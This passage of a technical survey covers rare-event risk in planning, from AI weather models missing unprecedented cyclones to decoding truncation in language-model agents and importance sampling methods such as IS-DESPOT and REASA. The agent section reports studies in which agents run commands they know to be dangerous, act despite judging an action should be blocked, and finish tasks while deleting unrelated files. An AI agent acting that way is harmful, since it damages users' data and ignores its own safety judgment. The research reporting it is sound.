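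The advantage varies with the kind of weather. The four AI systems that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested beat the physics-based system on heat and cold records at almost every lead time, but their advantage on wind records shrank as the margin over the old record grew. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that one AI model, FGN, gave better probabilistic forecasts of position than the physics-based system for about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025. FGN still underestimated the strongest winds. The historical dataset used to train such models also understates these winds, so some of the error may come from the data.

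*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* supports this explanation. It describes a model trained on a cyclone database as well as the usual atmospheric data. The model predicted storm intensity better than specialized regional models, even though its input was much coarser.

### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

The records in these tests were local. A temperature that is new for one place in March may be common somewhere else, where a global model's training data includes it. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest storms from the training data to find out what happens when a model has no comparable examples from anywhere. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

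They trained an AI weather model called FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, in five versions:

- The full data.
- The data without any moment at which pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which roughly removes all cyclones of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data.
- A control that also lost a quarter of the data, but at random and without losing any strong cyclones.
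- The data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific only.
- The data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only.

For each version, they trained five networks from different random starting weights. They tested each network on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm. This gave 5,100 forecasts per version from each of two starting times.

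The networks trained on the full data and on the control data forecast the storms fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa, whereas the real storms fell below 970 hPa. A few of their forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. When Sun and colleagues started these networks from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, the networks weakened it. This is the imagined-rollout problem in a real system, because running thousands of extra forecasts could not produce a storm that the model had not learned to simulate.

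The control rules out lack of data as the cause. It also removes most of the objection about averages, because every version used the same training method and only the versions trained without strong cyclones failed so badly. Common accuracy scores did not reveal the failure, because all three versions that Sun and colleagues compared were about equally good at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks.

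Networks trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean did much better there than networks trained without any strong cyclones. In the western Pacific, they matched the networks trained on the full data on 3 of 13 storms. They had evidently carried over something from storms in other oceans. Storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure but form differently, did not help in this way. The good results on local heat records are consistent with this transfer between regions. A follow-up, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, examines the same kind of transfer for Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024.

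Sun and colleagues studied one model, FourCastNet, and one type of event. They expect other AI weather models to share the weakness but have not shown that they do. FourCastNet is deterministic, so removing the same type of event from the training data of a newer probabilistic model would show whether representing a range of futures helps with events that have no counterpart in training.

Giving rare examples more weight in training cannot help when there are none. Sun and colleagues think it is more promising to generate strong storms with physics-based models and add them to the training data. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They adjusted its starting conditions until a weather model turned it west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012. The altered storm's pressure fell more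 than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data, although a model trained on them will reproduce any errors in the model that generated them.

### Ensembles and blind spots

A common way to detect gaps in a model is to train several networks from different starting weights or on different random samples of the same records. Their predictions tend to differ more where records are scarce. A planner can then avoid states where the predictions differ, or subtract a penalty for the difference from an action's value.

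Disagreement between models can reveal a crash that appears only once in the records. If five models each train on 500 records drawn with replacement from the original 500, about two of them will miss the crash, so the models' values for the shortcut will differ widely. If the original records contain no crash, all five models will value the shortcut at +1. Disagreement is a sign that a state is unfamiliar, but the agent may have taken the shortcut many times without crashing yet.

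A model may give no useful warning even when it encounters an unfamiliar state. Sun and colleagues produced 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee (2023) using five networks trained without strong cyclones. In every forecast, the storm weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days. Because the forecasts all showed a moderate storm, they gave no sign that anything was wrong.

Such gaps are more dangerous when an agent optimizes inside its model. Suppose a car can drive at ten speeds, faster driving earns more, and the model is learned from records of careful drivers who never used the top two speeds. In reality those speeds often end in a crash, but the model extends the upward trend from the lower ones. A policy that picked speeds at random would choose the top two 20% of the time, while the optimized policy always chooses the highest because the model predicts that it earns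 the most. This is the optimizer's curse again, caused by errors in the model instead of lucky samples.

In Talvitie's bound, half the weight in the measure of model error falls on the states and actions that the new policy visits, which may be quite different from those in the records. The paper's training method therefore uses the latest policy to collect much of its new data, refits the model, and repeats. This would correct the car's mistake about high speeds, but only after the car had crashed at those speeds.

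### Planning against the worst model in a set

Robust Sparse Sampling, the modified sparse sampling in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, allows for errors in the model by replacing its single predicted distribution with an *uncertainty set*. The set contains every distribution within ρ of the model's in total variation distance, which is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. The planner values each action under the worst distribution in the set, then takes the action with the highest value.

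The set contains infinitely many distributions, but the worst is easy to find. The paper assumes a permanent failure state worth 0, the lowest possible value. The worst distribution moves a share ρ of the probability from the best outcomes to the failure state. With 50 samples per action and ρ = 0.1, the planner in effect replaces the five best values with zero before averaging. Sorting the values adds little to the running time.

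The set can include a crash to which the model gives zero probability. If all the records of the shortcut are safe and ρ = 0.001, the planner moves 0.001 of the probability to the crash and values the shortcut at −9.001. Any ρ above 1 in 10,001 makes the shortcut's value negative. But if the planner applies the same ρ to waiting, it also gives waiting a 0.001 probability of a crash. Waiting is then worth −10, so the shortcut looks better by about one point, as it did with Laplace smoothing. The planner makes the right choice only if ρ is larger for the shortcut than for waiting.

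The paper proves that Robust Sparse Sampling comes within any chosen margin ε of the best possible worst-case value, given enough samples and depth. As with ordinary sparse sampling, the number of samples required is enormous. With four actions, γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the formula gives about 1.7 billion samples per action at every state in a tree 22 steps deep. This number grows with 1/ρ², so it is about 10,000 times larger for ρ = 0.001. The theorem does not cover the experiments, which used 50 samples and three steps, or 10 samples and five steps.

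In the first experiment, an agent crossed an eight-by-eight grid of slippery ice with holes. It moved in its chosen direction 40% of the time and otherwise slipped sideways. The planning model overstated this probability by ρ next to holes. The table gives the average return over 1,000 runs. An ordinary planner with the correct model earned 0.249.

| Model error ρ | Robust Sparse Sampling | Sparse sampling |
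|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.123 |
| 0.3 | 0.145 | 0.109 |
| 0.4 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| 0.6 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

The standard errors are about 0.01, so the first row shows no clear difference, but the robust planner did better in the others. In the second experiment, an agent balanced a pole on a cart that became much less stable in a narrow zone, and the planning model treated that zone as normal. The robust planner did worse than the ordinary one when the extra instability was small and better when it was large.

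These errors were much larger than a missing one-in-a-thousand event, so the experiments do not test rare outcomes directly. The planner also used its robust calculation only in the states where the model was wrong, and on the ice its ρ matched the true size of the error. A designer would rarely know which states the model gets wrong or how large the error is. Using a cautious ρ everywhere can make the planner too pessimistic, because it assumes the worst at each step separately. With ρ = 0.01, it calculates a 63% chance of failure over 100 steps.

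A robust planner protects only against the alternatives in its set. Some robust planners measure distance by relative entropy, which becomes infinite when an alternative gives any probability to an outcome that the model puts at zero. Their sets therefore exclude the unseen crash, however large the designer makes them. Total variation avoids this problem, but ρ can still be too small. The supplement to *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* describes a version with a separate ρ for each state and action, in which the planner returns to ordinary averaging wherever ρ is zero. The paper recommends this for parts of the environment that are well understood from ample data. After 500 safe passages, a designer might easily put the shortcut in that category, and the planner would then value it at +1 and take it.

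## Truncated decoding and unlikely consequences in language-model agents

Some agents use a language model to predict the results of their actions. Even if the model gives an unlikely danger a realistic probability, the program that turns the model's probabilities into text often sets small ones to zero. The danger then never appears, however many predictions the agent samples.

### Decoding methods

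A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

*Decoding* is the procedure for picking tokens. The plainest method, which *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) calls ancestral sampling, draws each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it. Other common methods change the probabilities or restrict the choice:

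- *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at each step and sets all others to zero.
- *Beam search* keeps the b most probable partial texts, extends each by one token, and again keeps the best b. It returns the most probable finished text it has found, so every other text gets zero.
- *Temperature* raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature T below 1 shrinks small probabilities but sets none of them to zero.
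- *Top-k sampling* keeps the k most probable tokens and sets the rest to zero.
- *Top-p sampling*, or nucleus sampling, ranks tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p. Everything below that group gets zero.
- *Min-p sampling* sets to zero any token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most probable token's. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, recommend a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1.

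Beam search can find a more probable text than greedy decoding does. If the most likely first token has a probability of 0.6 and its most likely continuation has a probability of 0.3, greedy decoding produces a text with a probability of 0.18. Beam search with a beam width of two also keeps the second most likely first token. If that token has a probability of 0.4 and its most likely continuation has a probability of 0.9, beam search finds a text with a probability of 0.36.

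Suppose an agent asks a language model what a command will do, and each possible answer is a single token. The model assigns a probability of 0.97 to "nothing", 0.02 to "a warning" and 0.01 to "data loss". At p = 0.95, top-p sampling keeps only "nothing", because its probability alone exceeds the threshold.

| Method | "Nothing" | "A warning" | "Data loss" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 97% | 2% | 1% |
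| Greedy decoding or beam search | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 99.5% | 0.39% | 0.14% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 98% | 2% | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.98 | 98% | 2% | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A developer would need a top-p threshold above 0.99 or a min-p fraction of about 0.01 to keep "data loss". A high temperature makes unlikely answers more probable. At T = 2, the probability of "data loss" rises to 8.2%, and applying top-p at 0.95 afterwards keeps all three answers.

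Suppose the agent values "nothing" at +1, a warning at 0 and data loss at −10,000. Under the model's probabilities, the expected value of running the command is 0.97 − 100 = −99.03. With ancestral sampling, 100 predictions all miss data loss 36.6% of the time, and 300 all miss it 4.9% of the time. With top-p at 0.95, every prediction is "nothing", so the estimate is +1 however many predictions the agent samples. The effect is the same as if the programmer had left data loss out of the simulator, even though the model gives it a 1% probability.

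### Why developers truncate

Truncation usually makes text better. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) reports that with GPT-2, then a leading language model, beam search led to endless repetition and ancestral sampling produced incoherent text. It attributes the incoherence to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together get too much probability. If unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, 87% of 200-token texts will contain at least one, and the model's later predictions are then based on that mistake. The paper introduced top-p sampling to remove this tail while keeping more candidates where many continuations are reasonable.

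Truncation can also improve accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, a small language model, on school mathematics problems at a temperature of 1. It solved 17.5% of them without truncation, 27.7% with top-p and 30.9% with min-p.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, offer a theoretical explanation. A model's errors can give some probability to tokens that could never occur. They prove that discarding tokens below a suitable threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a true probability above zero, but the discarded tokens may include possible ones too. The 1% for "data loss" could be noise or a correct estimate of a real danger, and a threshold treats both the same way.

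### Repeated truncation

If a program removes 1% of the probability at each of 200 steps, the texts it can still produce have a combined probability of 13% under the full model. Many of the lost texts are garbled or reword the ones that remain, so this figure does not measure how many meanings are lost.

The effect is clearer when a risk recurs at every step. Suppose a model simulates a nightly backup, one night per line, and gives failure a probability of 0.001 each night. Over 500 nights, the chance of at least one failure is 39%. Top-p at 0.95 removes the failure every night, so the simulated backup never fails. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) proves a similar result about the token that marks the end of a text. Even if a model is certain to produce this token eventually without truncation, truncated decoding can continue forever if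 it discards the token at every step.

Truncation can leave an improbable event possible if the event develops through more likely stages. In the version of the shortcut where a skid, a spin and a crash each have a probability of 0.1, the safe alternative at each stage has a probability of 0.9. This is below the top-p threshold of 0.95, so top-p keeps both outcomes, and the crash retains its full probability of 0.001. If the model instead predicts the crash in a single token with a probability of 0.001, top-p removes it.

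### How wording saves or loses an outcome

Decoding selects tokens, but an agent acts on their meaning, and one meaning can have many wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how "computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability, so that a correct answer can lose to a wrong one with only one common wording. Suppose data loss has a total probability of 0.6, split equally among three phrases, and "nothing" has 0.4. Greedy decoding answers "nothing", because each phrase for data loss has a probability of only 0.2.

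The same competition affects truncation. Suppose "nothing" has a probability of 0.94 and data loss has 0.06. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 sets the threshold at 0.047, so it keeps data loss if the model has one phrase for it but removes it if the model divides the 0.06 equally among six phrases. Splitting the safe outcome can have the opposite effect. If ten phrases for "nothing" each have a probability of 0.097, the threshold drops to about 0.005 and min-p keeps "data loss" at 0.01. Top-p at 0.95 would still remove it, because the ten safe phrases together reach 0.97.

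Sentence structure also affects whether truncation removes an outcome. A model might begin 90% of its answers with "Nothing" and 10% with "Usually nothing, but", then follow the longer opening with "a warning" 90% of the time and "data loss" 10% of the time. Data loss still has an overall probability of 0.01, but top-p at 0.95 now keeps it because each of the two choices leading to it has a probability of 0.1.

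*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that unlisted wordings cannot change which answer to a multiple-choice question is most likely if their total probability is less than the gap between the two leading choices. This guarantee covers only the top answer, so it is little help to an agent that needs to know about the third most likely.

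### From missing words to missed consequences

Truncation removes unlikely words. This makes an agent overlook unlikely consequences only if it judges its actions by sampled predictions. An agent could instead use the model's probabilities directly, as Jones and colleagues do to forecast harmful answers. If the model assigns "data loss" a probability of 0.01, the agent can then include that risk when it judges the action.

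An agent could also ask what could go wrong with the command. "It could delete your files" may well be the most likely answer to that question, in which case even greedy decoding will produce it. The answer includes the risk but not its probability, so the agent still has to decide how much weight to give it.

In many agents, the model writes the next command without first predicting its consequences, and truncation removes unlikely commands. If the model would write a destructive command 1% of the time, top-p sampling at 0.95 may prevent it, which makes the agent safer. Measuring how often such rare outputs occur is a rare-event simulation problem.

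Agents also take actions that they can identify as dangerous when asked. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked language models questions such as whether a command that deletes every file on a computer is dangerous. The models passed more than 98% of these tests. Their scores fell by more than 23% when they had to identify the same kinds of risk in records of an agent at work, and when they acted as agents, they passed fewer than 26% of the tests. A separate checking program, which first rewrote each situation in general terms, reduced risky actions by 55.3%. Since the models evidently knew the risks and could express them, the removal of words by truncation is a poor explanation for most of these failures.

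*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) found that some models preferred an action even when they judged that it should be blocked. Changes to a model's internal activity that strongly altered its stated judgment affected its preferred action much less. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested 20 models by having each continue records of agents that were cut off at a dangerous moment. Leading models chose an unsafe action in 27–40% of cases where the request had no safe solution, compared with 5–7% where it had one. This suggests that pressure to complete the task also contributes to unsafe choices.

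### Agents that simulate outcomes with a language model

Truncation matters most for agents that use a language model in place of a simulator. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, Reasoning via Planning (RAP). RAP combines Monte Carlo tree search with a language model that both proposes several actions for each state and describes the state that would follow each action. Hao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and up to 20 search iterations per problem. RAP solved 42% of block-stacking problems that needed six moves, while the same model solved none by reasoning step by step.

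RAP samples one next state for each proposed action and stores it. Later iterations explore other actions and later steps, but they reuse the stored state instead of sampling the action's result again. At a temperature of 0.8, RAP has about a 0.3% chance of storing "data loss" for the command. If it did, the search would treat data loss as the certain result.

One of RAP's rewards for mathematics problems also does not depend on how harmful an outcome is. It comes from sampling several answers and taking the share that agree with the most common one. For the command, at the same temperature, this share would be about 0.99 on average, whether the remaining 1% predicted a harmless warning or the loss of every file. A command that was certain to destroy data would get the full reward of 1. The design suits the tasks that Hao and colleagues chose, where each action has one correct result and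 disagreement means the model has probably made a mistake. It would not suit an environment where actions can have several results.

Websites are such an environment, and many actions on them, such as placing an order, are hard to undo. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore built WebDreamer, an agent that simulates its actions before taking them:

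1. The language model proposes several actions and filters out the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, it describes how the page would change.
3. It scores each simulated result as 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track, and 0 otherwise.
4. The agent averages the scores over several simulations, whose number the paper does not give, and takes the action with the highest average.

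With GPT-4o as the simulator, WebDreamer completed 37% of tasks on a test with real websites, compared with 26% for an agent that acted without simulating. Scoring the proposed actions without simulating them produced only a small part of the improvement. Simulating one step ahead worked best. In longer simulations, the model's predictions tended to include helpful actions that the predicted page did not offer, which made all the options look promising.

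As with reward clipping, even perfect sampling would not make WebDreamer avoid a rare disaster, because its lowest score is 0. An action that completes the task with probability 0.99 and destroys the user's data with probability 0.01 has an average score of 0.99. A harmless action that only makes progress scores 0.5, so the agent takes the dangerous one.

The scores also measure only progress on the task. An action that does what the user asked but deletes unrelated files can still score 1. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this "harmful success" in agents that write and run code, and warns that users may not notice the damage because the task appears to have gone well.

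Several research groups have since trained models specifically to simulate environments. Gu and colleagues trained a smaller simulator on 3.1 million interactions with web pages, after removing failed interactions and potentially harmful data. They filtered the data for practical reasons, but this may also have left fewer examples of things going wrong. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists WebEvolver and WebWorld among the later systems, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven kinds of environment, including the command line.

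These simulators usually predict what the agent will see next, which may reveal little about what has changed. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) notes that deleting a file may produce no informative output. A simulator that predicts no output can therefore be correct even when data loss is certain. A simulator may also lack the facts it needs. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) observes that a realistic environment may be too large to describe in one prompt, so the prompt may omit facts that determine the result, such as that a folder holds the only copy of a file.

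The optimizer's curse affects these agents too. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), an agent playing a game against several opponents used a language model to predict the result of each possible move. When the model had no information about the opponents' moves, considering more options raised the predicted gain of the chosen move but not its actual gain.

### Do agents foresee harmful side effects?

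*SafePred* (2026) uses a language model to predict the risks of each action a computer-operating agent is about to take. These predictions reduced unsafe behaviour in tests. The paper's analysis suggests that the remaining failures came from the model's reasoning and the quality of the written safety policy.

Later experiments are less encouraging. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received no predictions, agents that could consult predictions as advice, and agents with a program that blocked actions when it predicted a violation. On digital office tasks, blocking raised the safety scores of all four models tested, for example from 72.5 to 78.3 for GPT-5.6-Terra, but used about six times as many tokens. Advice raised the scores of two models and lowered those of the other two. On simulated household tasks,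 blocking increased the share of tasks that one model completed safely from 20% to 33%, but reduced it for the other three.

Zhao and colleagues then compared the predictions with records of what had happened. Models could be accurate overall and still miss many risky actions, especially when predicting several steps ahead. For example, if only one action in a hundred is harmful, a model that always predicts "safe" is 99% accurate but misses every harmful action.

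Better predictions would not necessarily make the agents safer. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained, perhaps because any interruption made the agent reconsider. When they instead verified the predictions in an isolated test environment, agents that received them still broke safety rules.

These results show that agents miss harmful consequences, but not that decoding is the reason. Zhao and colleagues varied the model, the safety rules it received, how far ahead it predicted and whether it predicted step by step, but did not compare truncated with untruncated predictions. Nguyen and colleagues did compare decoding methods, but measured correct answers and writing quality. A direct test would give one model commands with known failure rates, change only the truncation, and record how often the agent ran the dangerous ones. Without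 such evidence, the claim that truncation makes agents neglect consequences rests on how the algorithms work.

### Small probabilities in the prompt

Sometimes the prompt states a probability, so the agent does not have to predict it. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) offers language models a choice between $5 for certain and a 0.001 chance of $5,000, then repeats the question with losses, following an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Both options have the same expected value, so preferring the gamble for gains and the certain option for losses would suggest that a model gives the 0.001 chance too much weight. Because the probability is already in the prompt, truncation can only make the model's choice more consistent. For example, a model that gives one option a probability of 0.96 will choose it every time with top-p at 0.95.

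*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 language models choices between two gambles, asking each question ten times at a temperature of 1. Among the leading models, those trained for step-by-step reasoning chose much as an expected-value maximizer would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models, the correlations were below 0.5, and choices depended strongly on the order of the options and whether they were described as gains or losses. These correlations pool all the choices, so they do not show how a model treats a probability as small as 0.001.

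Wording also changes how much risk a model accepts. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave five models the same kind of choice in different scenarios and as bare numbers. It found that the description of the situation affected their choices, beyond the effect of whether the outcomes were gains or losses. A model's response to an abstract gamble may therefore not reliably predict how it will treat the same odds when it is about to run a command.

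People also treat rare events differently depending on how they learn about them. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) explains that people tend to give rare events too little weight when they learn from experience. Theories of choice from stated odds predict too much weight. Ge and colleagues looked for a similar gap in language models by replacing the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. All the leading models moved away from expected-value choices, the reasoning models moderately and the conversational models sharply. The lists themselves can also mislead, because most would not include a loss with a probability of 0.001, and even a perfect reasoner could not work out the size of the missing loss from such a list.

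## Importance sampling for planners and learners

A planner with an accurate simulator can use *importance sampling*, in which it simulates crashes far more often than they really happen, then gives each one less weight when it averages the returns. For the shortcut, this makes ten rollouts as informative as thousands of natural ones. The technique works well only if somebody knows beforehand which events to produce.

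### The reweighted estimate

Let p(x) be the true probability of an outcome x, and f(x) its return. The planner wants the average of f(x) under p, but draws its n outcomes from a different distribution, q. It multiplies each return by a weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and averages the results:

estimate = [w(x₁)f(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)f(xₙ)] / n.

This estimate is unbiased, because q cancels out of the expected value of each term:

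Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x) = Σ p(x)f(x).

The cancellation requires q to give some probability to every outcome that contributes to the true average.

Suppose the simulator makes the car crash in half of all rollouts of the shortcut. A crash then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a safe passage has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. Each crash contributes −20 and each safe passage +1.998. Their average is −9.001, the true value. Without the weights, the planner would estimate the value at −4,999.5.

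The variance is about 99,920 for the natural returns and about 121 for the weighted returns, so ten weighted rollouts are as accurate as about 8,260 natural ones. With ten weighted rollouts, the planner takes the shortcut only if none of them contains a crash, which happens in one batch out of 1,024. It would need about 6,900 natural rollouts to take the shortcut as rarely.

In that one unlucky batch, the estimate is +1.998, more than the shortcut's highest possible return, because the ten weights add up to 19.98 instead of 10. Some planners prevent this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This *normalized* estimate is biased, but the bias disappears as n grows, and in many problems the estimate varies less than the unnormalized one. It does worse on the shortcut because one batch in 1,024 consists of ten crashes and gives an estimate of −10,000, which lowers the average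 ten-rollout estimate to about −21.6.

### Choosing what to oversample

If μ is the true average, the variance of one weighted return is

Σ p(x)²f(x)²/q(x) − μ².

The variance is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)|f(x)|, the probability of an outcome times the absolute value of its return, because every weighted return then has the same absolute value. For the shortcut, this product is 10 for the crash and 0.999 for the safe passage, so the best share of crashes in the sample is 10/10.999, or 91%. Each weighted return is then either −10.999 or +10.999, and the variance falls to about 40.

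If all returns have the same sign, the weighted returns under the best distribution are identical, so a single rollout gives the exact answer. Frank's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (2009), explains that this distribution is only of theoretical interest because constructing it requires already knowing the value that the planner is trying to estimate.

A rough guess at the best sampling rate is often good enough. Sampling crashes half the time, instead of the ideal 91%, gives only three times the smallest possible variance. Frank warns, however, that sampling rare events too often leaves too few normal samples for the estimate. At 99.9% crashes, this shortage makes the variance about 1,020, which is 25 times the minimum but still roughly a hundredth of the variance at the natural crash rate.

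### IS-DESPOT

DESPOT plans with a fixed set of K scenarios, which it samples according to their natural probabilities. In *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, Luo, Bai and colleagues present IS-DESPOT, a version that draws the scenarios from a distribution favouring important events. It multiplies each reward by the weights of all the chance events that led to it, then searches the tree as DESPOT does.

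The return from a starting state is itself random, so the best distribution has to allow for its spread as well as its average. Luo and colleagues prove that the planner should sample a state s in proportion to

p(s) × √(mean² + variance),

where the mean and variance are those of the return from s. The formula strictly holds for one fixed policy, whereas the planner compares many. They also prove that the same distribution works nearly as well for policies whose returns have a similar mean and variance.

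The simplest test adapts a classic problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agent can open a door or listen first. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and gives the correct answer 85% of the time. Opening the door without the tiger earns a reward of 10. In the new version, AsymmetricTiger, the tiger is behind the right-hand door with a probability of only 0.01, but opening that door when the tiger is there carries a penalty of 10,000.

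Practice runs with ordinary DESPOT gave a mean return of 4.36 and a variance of 7.34 with the tiger on the left. With the tiger on the right, the mean was −65.84 and the variance about 567,000. The formula then gives

left: 0.99 × √(4.36² + 7.34) ≈ 5.1

right: 0.01 × √(65.84² + 567,000) ≈ 7.6

so IS-DESPOT puts the tiger behind the right door in 60% of its scenarios. With K = 32, it played almost as well as the best possible policy. Plain DESPOT did not reach that level even with K = 500.

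The 500 scenarios probably become too few only after the agent listens. Before that, the tiger is on the right with a probability of 1%, and 500 scenarios miss that case less than 1% of the time. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, the probability that the tiger is on the right falls to about 0.18%. Opening the right door would still lose 7.8 on average, but 500 natural scenarios miss the tiger there 41% of the time. If IS-DESPOT applies its formula to the new probability, it puts the tiger on the right in about 21% of scenarios, and 32 scenarios drawn this way miss it less than 0.1% of the time.

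Luo and colleagues compared four planners on five tasks, with one second of planning per step. The table gives average total discounted rewards. POMCP is the tree-search planner described earlier, and the last two columns show results for IS-DESPOT with ordinary and normalized weights.

| Task | POMCP | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsymmetricTiger | −5.60 | −2.20 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
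| CollisionAvoidance | −4.19 | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
| Demining | −17.11 | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
| RockSample | 15.32 | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |
| Pocman | 294.16 | 317.90 | 315.13 | 326.92 |

In Demining, a robot searches a ten-by-ten field in which each cell has a 5% chance of holding a mine. Stepping on a mine carries a penalty of 1,000 and ends the run. Both versions of IS-DESPOT scored much better than DESPOT, and their robots set off fewer mines. In CollisionAvoidance, an aircraft crosses a grid towards a randomly moving obstacle, and the penalty for a collision is also 1,000. Normalized IS-DESPOT clearly beat DESPOT there, but the margins of error for ordinary IS-DESPOT and DESPOT overlap.

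The three DESPOT versions scored about the same on RockSample, in which a robot collects rocks of uncertain quality and no rare event has serious consequences. Luo and colleagues also point out that importance sampling doesn't help on the original tiger problem, where the two positions are equally likely and equally bad, so the best distribution to sample from is the natural one.

For each task, the researchers learned the sampling distribution by running ordinary DESPOT 50,000 times in simulation. They grouped the states it visited by a few hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest mine, and measured the mean and variance of the returns in each group. They also tried setting the distribution by hand for Pocman, a maze game in which the player cannot always see the ghosts. The hand-set distribution made the ghosts chase the player more often, by the same amount at every distance,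 and scored 317.02, no better than ordinary DESPOT. The learned distribution varied the increase with distance and scored 326.92.

Luo and colleagues then tried the planner on a small self-driving vehicle among pedestrians. They did not have enough driving data to learn a distribution, so they examined near-collisions under DESPOT and identified three causes: a pedestrian who suddenly changes direction, braking commands that fail several times in a row, and a distracted pedestrian who walks straight into the vehicle. They raised the probability of all three in the scenarios.

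In a scene staged on a university plaza, a pedestrian headed for a shop and then turned towards a garage. DESPOT had almost no scenarios with the turn, so it accelerated and then had to make an emergency stop. IS-DESPOT held its speed and slowed down in time. This scene is only an illustration, but in 15,000 simulated trials with each planner, IS-DESPOT's collision rate was nearly four times lower than DESPOT's, with similar travel times. Raising the penalty for a collision hardly changed DESPOT's collision rate. This supports the paper's explanation that DESPOT was failing to sample collisions, because a larger penalty has no effect on a plan if none of its scenarios includes the collision.

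### REASA

Learning agents can use the same idea if they train in a simulator. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, the paper that preceded Frank's thesis and shares its title, describe the environment as a mixture of normal and rare transitions:

p(s′|s, a) = (1 − ε) f(s′|s, a) + ε g(s′|s).

In state s, a rare event happens with probability ε. If it happens, g determines the next state. Otherwise, f determines the next state based on the agent's action a. The action does not appear in g because the agent can neither cause nor prevent the event. Frank and colleagues give the example of a gust of wind that rolls a robot over.

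Their algorithm, REASA (rare event adaptive stochastic approximation), estimates the value of a fixed policy by temporal-difference learning. The simulator replaces ε with a higher or lower probability, ε̂, which the algorithm adjusts as it learns. It starts with ε̂ = 1/2 in every state, then repeats these steps:

1. The agent picks an action according to its policy.
2. The simulator triggers a rare event with probability ε̂, then returns a reward r and a next state s′.
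3. The algorithm sets the weight w to ε/ε̂ if the event occurred and to (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if it did not.
4. It moves its estimate V(s) a small step towards w[r + γV(s′)]. It can also pass part of the correction back to states the agent visited earlier.
5. It updates one of two running averages, T for rare transitions or U for normal ones. These estimate how much each kind of transition contributes to the value of s.
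6. It sets ε̂ to |T|/(|T| + |U|), but keeps it between a small number δ and 1 − δ so that neither kind of transition disappears.

For an agent that always takes the shortcut, T settles at −10 and U at 0.999. REASA therefore raises the crash probability to 10/10.999, or 91%, which is the best share calculated above.

The weights also make training steadier. With natural sampling and a fixed step size of 0.01, the estimate for the shortcut swings so widely that it is positive about 63% of the time. If half the samples are crashes, each crash pulls the estimate towards −20 instead of −10,000. The estimate then stays within a few points of −9 and is almost never positive. Like reward clipping, the weights make the updates smaller, but they don't change the average update.

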